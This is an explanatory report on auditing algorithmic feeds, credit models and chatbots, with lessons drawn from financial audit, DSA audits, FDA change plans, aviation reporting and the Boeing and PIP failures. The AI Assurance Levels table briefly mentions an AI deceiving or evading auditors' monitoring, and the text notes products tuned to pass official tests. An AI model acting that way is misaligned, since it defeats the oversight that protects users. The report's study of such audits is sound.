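Good contract terms don't remove all pressure on an evaluator. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers would not have learned about any of these choices from a list of redactions.

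## Borrowing from financial audit: standards, assurance and who pays

METR had to negotiate with Anthropic over what it could see and publish. Law and professional standards settle most such questions in advance for auditors of listed companies' accounts. Accounting firms also carry out most of the annual audits that the DSA requires, so there is already evidence of how well their methods work on algorithms.

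### The parts that could transfer

A company prepares its accounts under published rules, and its auditor checks them against the same rules, so two auditors of the same company should reach similar conclusions. No comparable rules define how much repetition makes a feed harmful, or how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, a question on which Upstart and its monitor never agreed.

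Auditing standards also rank evidence. A bank's letter confirming a company's balance counts for more than the company's own ledger, because the bank keeps separate records and has no stake in the result.

Auditors also set a materiality threshold, the size at which errors would change a reader's decisions. If a company earns €200 million before tax, its auditor might concentrate on errors that could add up to €10 million, or 5%. The European Commission requires a similar threshold for each duty in a DSA audit, expressed in words or numbers. But harm to users is harder to add up than money. A feed that badly hurts 3% of teenagers and no one else would fall below a threshold of 5% of users. An auditor should therefore set separate thresholds for vulnerable groups.

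Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has high but not absolute confidence and states a positive conclusion, such as "the company complied". With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. For example, an auditor who runs 30 independent chatbot conversations without a failure can truthfully report finding nothing wrong, but the failure rate could still be almost 10%. After the 300 clean conversations in the earlier example, it could be about 1%.

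The DSA requires reasonable assurance for every duty. An auditor could reach that level on approval rates for the bank in the earlier examples, because the bank has a complete record of its decisions. An auditor could rarely give more than limited assurance on a conclusion about teenagers' wellbeing, unless the platform had run a good experiment.

Financial auditors also face outside pressure to be careful. Companies, and in some countries investors, can sue an auditor whose negligence cost them money. Public bodies inspect auditors' work too. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts, and the US Congress then created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

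The DSA created no such inspectorate. Its nearest equivalent is a rule that each audit must cover how the previous year's audit complied with the law. A firm that audits the same client two years in a row therefore reviews its own work and must explain how it stayed objective.

### Banks' validation of models

Banks have their own tradition of checking statistical models. From 2011, the SR 11-7 guidance called for each model to be validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in the result. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

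The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the method. Validators still examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and watch for deterioration after launch. Banks should still subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from skilled, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure", so a validator who wants to report to someone other than the head of modelling now has less support. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

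The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's chatbot. In April the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The guidance is a useful precedent on trade secrets. Banks often buy models from companies that keep the code and data secret, but regulators still expect banks to understand the design of these models and to keep comparing their output with real outcomes.

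But validation is not an audit in the sense used here, because the validators usually work for the bank. It also has a different purpose. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a model can work well for the bank and still be inaccurate for one group of customers.

| | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8,000 | 320 | 380 |
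| Minority | 2,000 | 200 | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 520 | 520 |

The model predicted 43% more minority defaults than occurred, but a validator who looked only at the bank's overall losses would miss this because the total is exactly right. The bank may have refused other minority applicants who would have repaid. An outside auditor should still ask for the validators' files, which may record the model's known weaknesses, and then split the results by group.

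### Annual audits under the DSA

Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms hire and pay the firms that carry out their annual audits. The fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

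Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* attributes 17 of the first 19 audits to three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. These firms follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that the standard takes from financial audit. The examples below are illustrative.

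| Technique | For a company's accounts | For a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read an invoice | Read the ranking code or a safety policy |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch an engineer change a setting |
| Inquiry | Question the finance director | Question the safety team |
| Confirmation | Ask the bank for the balance | Ask users what the feed showed them |
| Re-performance | Recalculate the interest on a loan | Rerun the ranking for a logged session |

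Confirmation, in which an auditor checks a company's records with a third party, is the financial audit technique that transfers worst to platforms. A company's bank has its own record of the company's money, but usually nobody outside a platform has a record of what its feed showed. The closest substitute is data that volunteers donate.

### What the auditors of four platforms did

In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms. They read the public versions of four reports from the first round, published in 2024. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok.

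| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users control recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube tells minors from adults reasonably accurately, without giving figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
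| Don't target ads by sensitive traits | Checked which targeting options advertisers can choose | Noted that whoever controls a campaign's data is responsible for it by contract | Tested that the system blocks ads with banned keywords |

EY did more work on YouTube's recommendations than on Meta's, but a visible change in the output doesn't show how much control the user has. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the services differ. KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok's recommender and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion on claims that its report didn't support with figures. An auditor who is open about the limits of a test can therefore make a client look worse than its rivals.

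Accountants rely on checking controls because a company's bookkeeping is fairly stable. If two managers had to approve every payment in March, they probably still had to in June. A feed is less stable because it keeps learning from its users and engineers keep changing it. A control can also work as documented without doing what users want. An auditor could confirm that TikTok has a "not interested" button and that pressing it sends a signal to the ranking system, even if the feed went on showing similar videos, as the Commission suspects it does.

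The Commission's audit rules use accountants' three components of the risk of a wrong conclusion, which auditors often multiply together:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose a feed has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, the company's own controls miss 40% of breaches, and the auditor's tests miss 25% of those the controls miss. The chance that a breach occurs and goes undetected is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5%. But if the controls reveal nothing about what the feed shows, control risk, the chance that they miss a breach, is 100%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor's tests could then miss only 10% of breaches.

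A platform's explanations are no substitute for such tests. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who only checked that videos came with explanations would have found nothing wrong, and one who used the explanations to learn how the feed worked would have been misled.

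Solarova and colleagues could not see the reports' confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough work. They also research the kind of testing they recommend instead. But Holznagel, a lawyer who read most of the first-round reports, reached similar conclusions in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Holznagel notes that EY's YouTube report disclaims any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and that KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

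The Commission's rules already require more than this. Auditors must test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. They must also assess how a platform dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a safeguard, and their samples must take account of groups such as minors.

Auditors have also let platforms define the criteria. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so Meta decided what the law's vaguer terms meant. For decisions on users' complaints, it defined "without undue delay" as within 72 hours. EY objected to none of Meta's definitions in its report on Facebook, according to Holznagel. Facebook must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but campaigners had complained that the setting for it doesn't last. EY didn't mention this problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

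### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the 2024 round to conclude that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could also create risk.

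X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the next audit.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. The group advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same duty. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO withheld conclusions on ten provisions, including the duties on which FTI had been most critical.

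BDO explained that the Commission's investigation suggested X might not be complying. BDO said it couldn't identify every risk or design suitable tests because it had not seen the evidence or benchmarks behind that investigation. EY had given a similar reason for skipping parts of its Facebook audit. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal claims if they approve something the Commission later condemns.

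The argument about missing evidence is unconvincing, because a regulator may always know something an auditor doesn't, and the auditor can report its own findings and mention the investigation. An accountant whose client is in a dispute with the tax office still has to audit the tax bill. Holznagel adds that Article 37 contains no exemption for matters under investigation, and that EY acknowledged Facebook's full cooperation. The worry about liability is easier to understand, and lawmakers could reduce it by protecting auditors who reach an honest conclusion on good evidence.

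BDO still gave X a "negative" overall opinion, even though it reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. It stated that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. Under the Commission's rules, an overall negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. In the same situation, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

X's second audit, by BDO, told the public much less about the feed's risks than its first had, after X changed auditors. Companies can have good reasons to make such a change, and some EU laws require it. BDO accepts no responsibility for the report to anyone except X, so it faces little threat of lawsuits from others who rely on it. Albert reports that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. No dedicated inspectorate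 checks DSA audits for such conduct.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Audited services | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
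| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

The shares for each year add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This helped improve the average, because FTI's negative conclusions about X dropped out of the figures and BDO reached no conclusion on the most important of those duties.

The overall opinions are also hard to use. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative one. The adult webcam site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions. These results don't show that Stripchat is better run, because auditors used different methods and often didn't disclose which one they had used for each duty. No auditor reached a negative conclusion on the recommender rules, but those rules cover transparency and choice, so this doesn't show that the feeds are good for people.

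The 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports were still coming out at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. This gives auditors something closer to common criteria. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that it is not yet clear how far auditors will apply them. Google also added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks.

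An auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion and keep the client for at least another year. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It rejected the site's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites.

### ChatGPT comes under the same rules

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI will face the same annual risk assessments and audits as the large platforms. It has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026).

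Under the Commission's rules, a first audit covers a period that starts four months after the company receives notice of its designation. The auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. OpenAI's first report is therefore due around the end of 2027, and the public might not see it until the spring of 2028. OpenAI will probably have changed its models many times by then.

The designation leaves unclear which ChatGPT conversations an audit should cover. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and treated it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer users. OpenAI might argue that a long conversation about a user's loneliness has nothing to do with search. An auditor who accepted that argument would miss many of the conversations most relevant to wellbeing, so the audit contract should specify whether they are covered before testing starts.

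### A trial of pollution auditors

An experiment in India gives the best evidence of what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

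The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the others under the usual one. The reformed system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover honest measurement.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

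Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a strong sign that the auditors had made up or adjusted the numbers.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the results didn't depend only on which firms took part. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

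The trial shows that the package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without rechecks, because auditors who didn't fear being caught could still have invented readings to save work.

Several conditions of the Gujarat trial don't hold for AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed instrument or limit for a feed's effect on wellbeing. A second chimney reading should also be similar if the plant hasn't changed, whereas a feed may show two identical accounts different videos on the same day. The trial covered hundreds of plants and many auditors, but the EU has designated only 28 services, and a handful of firms audit nearly all of them.

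The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, whereas the main complaint about DSA auditors is that they test too little and withhold conclusions. Better incentives might make DSA auditors bolder, but wouldn't teach them how to test a recommender. The Gujarat plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could already order the worst polluters to close.

### Comparing the remedies

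| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | A levy on platforms, and staff to run it | The platform may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by the regulator | Each new auditor has to learn the system | Few firms are qualified and free of conflicts |
| Rotation | The same learning cost, every few years | A platform can use it to remove a critic |
| Rechecks | A second skilled team with the same access | They catch false findings but not missing ones |
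| Behavioural tests | Realistic accounts for each platform and question | Simulated users differ from real ones |

Central payment alone would probably achieve little. X paid FTI, and FTI still criticised it. X's power to replace FTI with a firm likely to say less weakened the audit. X could not have done that if the Commission had assigned the auditor. But the Commission also prosecutes platforms, so they might reasonably object to it choosing their auditor. A lottery among qualified firms, like the one in Gujarat, would address much of that objection. A cheaper compromise is joint appointment. Upstart, for example, paid for its monitor but did not choose it alone.

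Rotation helps if the platform doesn't control the timing or the replacement. The DSA's ten-year limit is too long to prevent an audit firm from growing dependent on a client, but a new auditor every year would spend much of its time learning how the platform works. A fixed term of perhaps four or five years, with no early dismissal unless the regulator agrees, would avoid both problems.

Rechecking some of an auditor's conclusions is an inexpensive way to guard against careless or dishonest work. If an auditor reaches conclusions on 75 duties and five are unsupported, a second team that rechecks 15 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. With only one unsupported conclusion, the chance falls to 20%, so the second team should always include the duties that matter most. For a feed, the first auditor would also have to save the account settings, the videos shown and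 the time of each session. Without these records, nobody could tell an auditor's mistake from an ordinary change in the feed.

Behavioural tests would do most to fill the gap that Solarova and colleagues found. The researchers sketch one for advertising to minors. Automated accounts posing as users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 would build up the same interests and then use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would count the ads that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't get significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

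That rule is wrong. A test with very few accounts would rarely find a significant difference, so almost any platform would fail. An ad for make-up might also match a beauty video the account is watching at the time, even if the platform did not use the account's history. A better test would compare two groups of accounts that both claim to be minors, one with a history of beauty videos and one without, while both watch the same new videos. If the first group sees clearly more beauty ads, the platform is probably using the accounts' history.

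Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current tests of this kind are technically demanding, cover only a small part of what users do, and often produce results that other researchers can't reproduce. They recommend adding the tests to ordinary audits, which also cover matters that test accounts can't examine, such as security and complaint handling. If the Commission could adopt only two of the five remedies, assignment and behavioural tests would be the best pair. Auditors can't learn what teenagers see by only reading policies, and they may stop looking for problems if the platform can replace them.

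## Borrowing from aviation, medical devices and other safety-critical industries

Even a good annual audit goes out of date because engineers keep changing the feed. Regulators in safety-critical industries such as aviation and medical devices check a product before anyone uses it and again when it changes, and they keep collecting evidence while it is in service.

### Approval before use and after major changes

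In the US, the maker of a medical device that poses more than a low risk generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The maker must usually apply again before changing what the device is for, or making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process suits a pacemaker but is slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a maker can get future changes approved in advance. The August 2025 version, summarised in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), keeps this approach.

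The maker submits a plan that lists a few specific changes, describes how the maker will implement and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Each test needs a pass mark set in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can release any update that follows the plan without a new application. If an update misses a pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update.

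The guidance gives examples of which changes need a new application. In one, software in an intensive-care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still catches about as many unstable patients. If the retrained version can also predict instability in advance, the maker has to apply again if it wants to advertise this. The maker of a skin-lesion program for doctors also has to apply again if it wants to offer the program directly to patients. Even a planned change needs a new application if the maker tests it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

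*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease, and its second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases and the old one 34. The plan required evidence that the share of cases detected had not fallen by 10 percentage points or more, and the new version easily met this requirement.

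That margin was generous. The old version caught only 41% of cases, so a new one could miss almost a quarter of the patients the old one had caught and still be within the margin. The first version had also been tested on the same 300 patients. A maker that keeps reusing one test set may gradually fit its product to those patients.

A similar plan for a loan model could limit how far each retraining may lower the approval ratio, the minority approval rate divided by the majority's. If the limit were a drop of 0.01 from the previous version, ten updates could lower the ratio from 0.90 to 0.80 without any of them breaking the limit. To guard against this, the FDA's guidance is for makers to compare each update with the original version as well as the latest one.

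The table suggests which updates a plan could cover and which should trigger a new test by the auditor.

| Update | What should happen before launch |
|---|---|
| Feed: weekly retraining on new viewing data, with the same ranking weights | The company reruns a fixed set of test accounts and checks agreed limits on repetition |
| Feed: more weight on replies or watch time | New test |
| Feed: autoplay added, or a looser limit on similar videos | New test |
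| Feed: opened to younger users | New test with accounts of that age |
| Loan model: monthly retraining with the same inputs | The bank compares accuracy and approval ratio with the original and latest versions |
| Loan model: new input, such as shopping data | New proxy test |
| Loan model: higher cut-off score | New test of the approval ratio, although the model hasn't changed |
| Loan model: used for mortgages as well as personal loans | Full new audit |

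Platforms would object that they run many experiments at the same time and sometimes need to act within hours, for example to stop a dangerous new trend. An auditor could let urgent safety fixes go live immediately and test them within days. The bigger obstacle is that no regulator can keep a feed off the market until it passes a test, as the FDA can with medical devices.

Change plans are also fairly new. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found documented plans for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer specified in the first assessment don't trigger a new one.

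### A confidential file for the regulator

A drug company often buys an ingredient from a supplier that keeps its manufacturing process secret. The FDA needs to know the process before it can approve the drug, but the supplier doesn't want its customer to learn it. The supplier can therefore send the details to the FDA in a drug master file.

The supplier then signs a letter that lets the FDA consult the file when it reviews a particular customer's application. Under FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), the agency never approves or rejects the file. If reviewers find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only the general subject. The supplier must warn customers of any relevant change early enough for them to update their applications.

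The wording of a letter of authorization can affect whether an application is approved. Johnson (2026), in *Letters of Authorization*, gives the example of a supplier whose file lists two factories, one of which has never been inspected. The FDA turns down an application from a drug company that buys only from the other factory, because it assumes that a customer uses everything in the file. Amending the letter to name the factory the company uses solves the problem.

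For loan models, a software vendor could file its list of inputs, its training data and the results of its search for less discriminatory models with a financial regulator. When a bank wants to use the model, the vendor would authorise the regulator to consult the file for that bank, naming the model version and the type of loan. If the reviewer found that the applicant's brand of phone was acting as a proxy for ethnicity, the vendor would learn which input caused the problem, but the bank would learn only that the model had an unresolved proxy problem. That would be enough for the bank to delay the launch or choose another vendor.

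One technical review could serve dozens of banks, but each bank would still have to test the model on its own applicants. Unlike the chemistry of a drug ingredient, which is the same in every tablet, a model's gap in approval rates between groups depends on who applies and where the bank sets its cut-off. The bank also needs to know enough about the inputs to give refused applicants the main reasons. US regulators don't normally approve individual credit models before banks use them, so nothing would trigger the review. The simplest trigger would be a rule that a bank may buy a secret model only if the vendor has submitted it for review.

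### Incident reports and separate investigations

Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System without giving the regulator evidence to use against them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system, but NASA runs it and has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it too. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before sharing what they learn.

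A federal rule bars the FAA from using Aviation Safety Reporting Program reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it can still avoid the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* limits this protection to people who reported within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations.

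NASA passes accident reports, with the names left in, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The board is independent of the FAA and can criticise it as freely as it can an airline. It investigates causes and recommends changes, but it doesn't punish anyone or decide who owes compensation.

The same division could work for AI. Engineers and bank analysts would report near misses to a body with no power to fine their employer, and a separate team would investigate serious cases. The protection should cover only the person who reports, so that a company can't escape a fine by reporting its own violation. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a regulator would need to set the actual values.

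| System | Serious event, for independent investigation | Near miss, for a confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | A hospital admits a minor for self-harm or an eating disorder, and videos on that subject made up over 20% of the minor's feed in the previous month | An update doubles the share of such videos for some minors before engineers reverse it |
| Loan model | A fault makes the bank wrongly refuse at least 50 people, most of them from one protected group | A tester finds before launch that a new input stands in for ethnicity |
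| Chatbot | A user comes to serious harm after the chatbot discouraged them from seeking help | Staff find replies of this kind, with no known harm |

Meeting one of these definitions doesn't show that the system caused the harm. To find out whether it did, the investigator would need a record of what the feed showed and what the user did, much as crash investigators need the flight recorder. Platforms would have to keep those records for months, but there are good privacy reasons to delete children's data quickly.

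A plane crash is obvious, but when a faulty model denies someone a loan, that person can't know that similar applicants were approved. Most useful reports would therefore have to come from staff. Regulators also shouldn't rank companies by their number of reports, because a company that encourages its staff to speak up will have more.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of credit models to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. From July 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

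### Alarms for a model in service

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem. An automatic alarm can catch a gradual change that nobody would report, but the auditor and the company have to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate.

Suppose the bank's alarm goes off when the monthly approval ratio falls below 0.8, and the true ratio stays at 0.85, with 60% of majority applicants and 51% of minority applicants approved. A fifth of applicants belong to the minority. The measured ratio will still vary by chance from month to month. The table gives the approximate probability of at least one false alarm in a year.

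| Applicants per month | Alarm after one month below 0.8 | Alarm after two successive months below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 7% | Under 0.1% |

Waiting for a second month greatly reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the true ratio dropped to 0.75, the two-month rule would have about a 60% chance of raising the alarm after the first two months at the smaller bank, compared with about 99% at the larger one. A small bank could combine several months of data, or treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a problem.

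A large platform has so many users that random variation hardly affects its usage figures, so its false alarms come from real events. Suppose an alarm goes off when the share of minors using the app between midnight and 5 a.m. is 10% higher than in the same week a year earlier. It might well have gone off across Europe during the football World Cup in North America in summer 2026, when many matches kicked off in the middle of the night European time.

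The platform can rule out such causes by withholding each major update from a random group of minors for a few weeks. If night-time use rises by 12% in both groups, the update didn't cause the increase. If it rises by 12% among minors who got the update and 2% among those who didn't, the update probably caused most of the increase. This alarm will miss minors who gave a false age when they signed up, and it measures lost sleep only indirectly.

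The company should decide in advance who will investigate an alarm, how quickly, and when it will reverse an update. Otherwise staff can keep finding reasons to wait. Too many false alarms can also delay action, because people stop responding to them.

### How certification failed at Boeing and PIP

Safety-critical industries have had disasters despite all these checks. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Boeing eventually certified 96% of its 737 MAX's parts itself, as Brundage and colleagues recount. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protection in 2020.

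In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made this software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not understand how much it had changed. A change plan for a feed could fail in the same way if the platform alone decides which updates are minor. An auditor can guard against this by checking a random sample of the updates the platform labels minor.

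The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier more directly, by filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Medical device makers in the EU choose and pay a private certifier, and PIP's was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The certifier checked PIP's quality procedures and announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered it in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires a surprise visit at least once every five years.

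An auditor can do the equivalent of a surprise visit on a loan model by choosing last week's applications without notice and having the bank rescore them on the spot. Surprise also helps against a more common trick, used by makers in several industries, of tuning products to do better in official tests than in ordinary use.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues draw on aviation and other safety-critical engineering, food and consumer-product testing, financial audit, and penetration testing (where companies hire experts to break into their systems). They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much an auditor must take on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

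| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of the system, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Partial view of the model's internals, full safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
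| 3: high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They count an early METR review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits, and expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came close to level 2 in its length and staff interviews, but it measured the speed of research instead of checking a safety claim.

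Under the proposal, each certificate would also list the model version and settings it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when these change significantly. Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating a sound finding about one product as a finding about the whole company. For instance, an auditor who tests only a platform's main feed may miss a teenagers' version that ranks videos differently.

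The levels are meant for safety and security claims by developers of the most capable general-purpose AI. Their scope includes addiction and emotional dependence, so they suit a companion chatbot built on such a model fairly well. Discrimination isn't among the listed risks, and most feeds and loan models aren't general-purpose AI, so applying the levels there goes beyond their intended use.

The levels are an imperfect fit because they measure depth of access and resistance to deception, and an audit may lack something else more. A bank's auditor may lack data on applicants' ethnicity, and an auditor of a social media feed may lack an experiment on wellbeing. Even a level 4 audit would provide neither if nobody has collected the data.

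### Audit schemes in law and in use by December 2026

Outside the DSA, few laws require an independent audit of an AI system. New York City has required one since July 2023 of employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the ratios between those rates. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a test for proxies.

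Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used covered software, but outsiders can't tell which.

The EU's AI Act makes limited use of outside auditors. Providers of credit-scoring models will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluation of severe risks, with some exceptions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code only partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence.

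Private standards are filling some of the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test advanced models, has published a baseline called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars pay that depends on the result. Companies in any industry can have an outside certifier check them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certifier examines the company's procedures, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP, and may never test how a model affects people.
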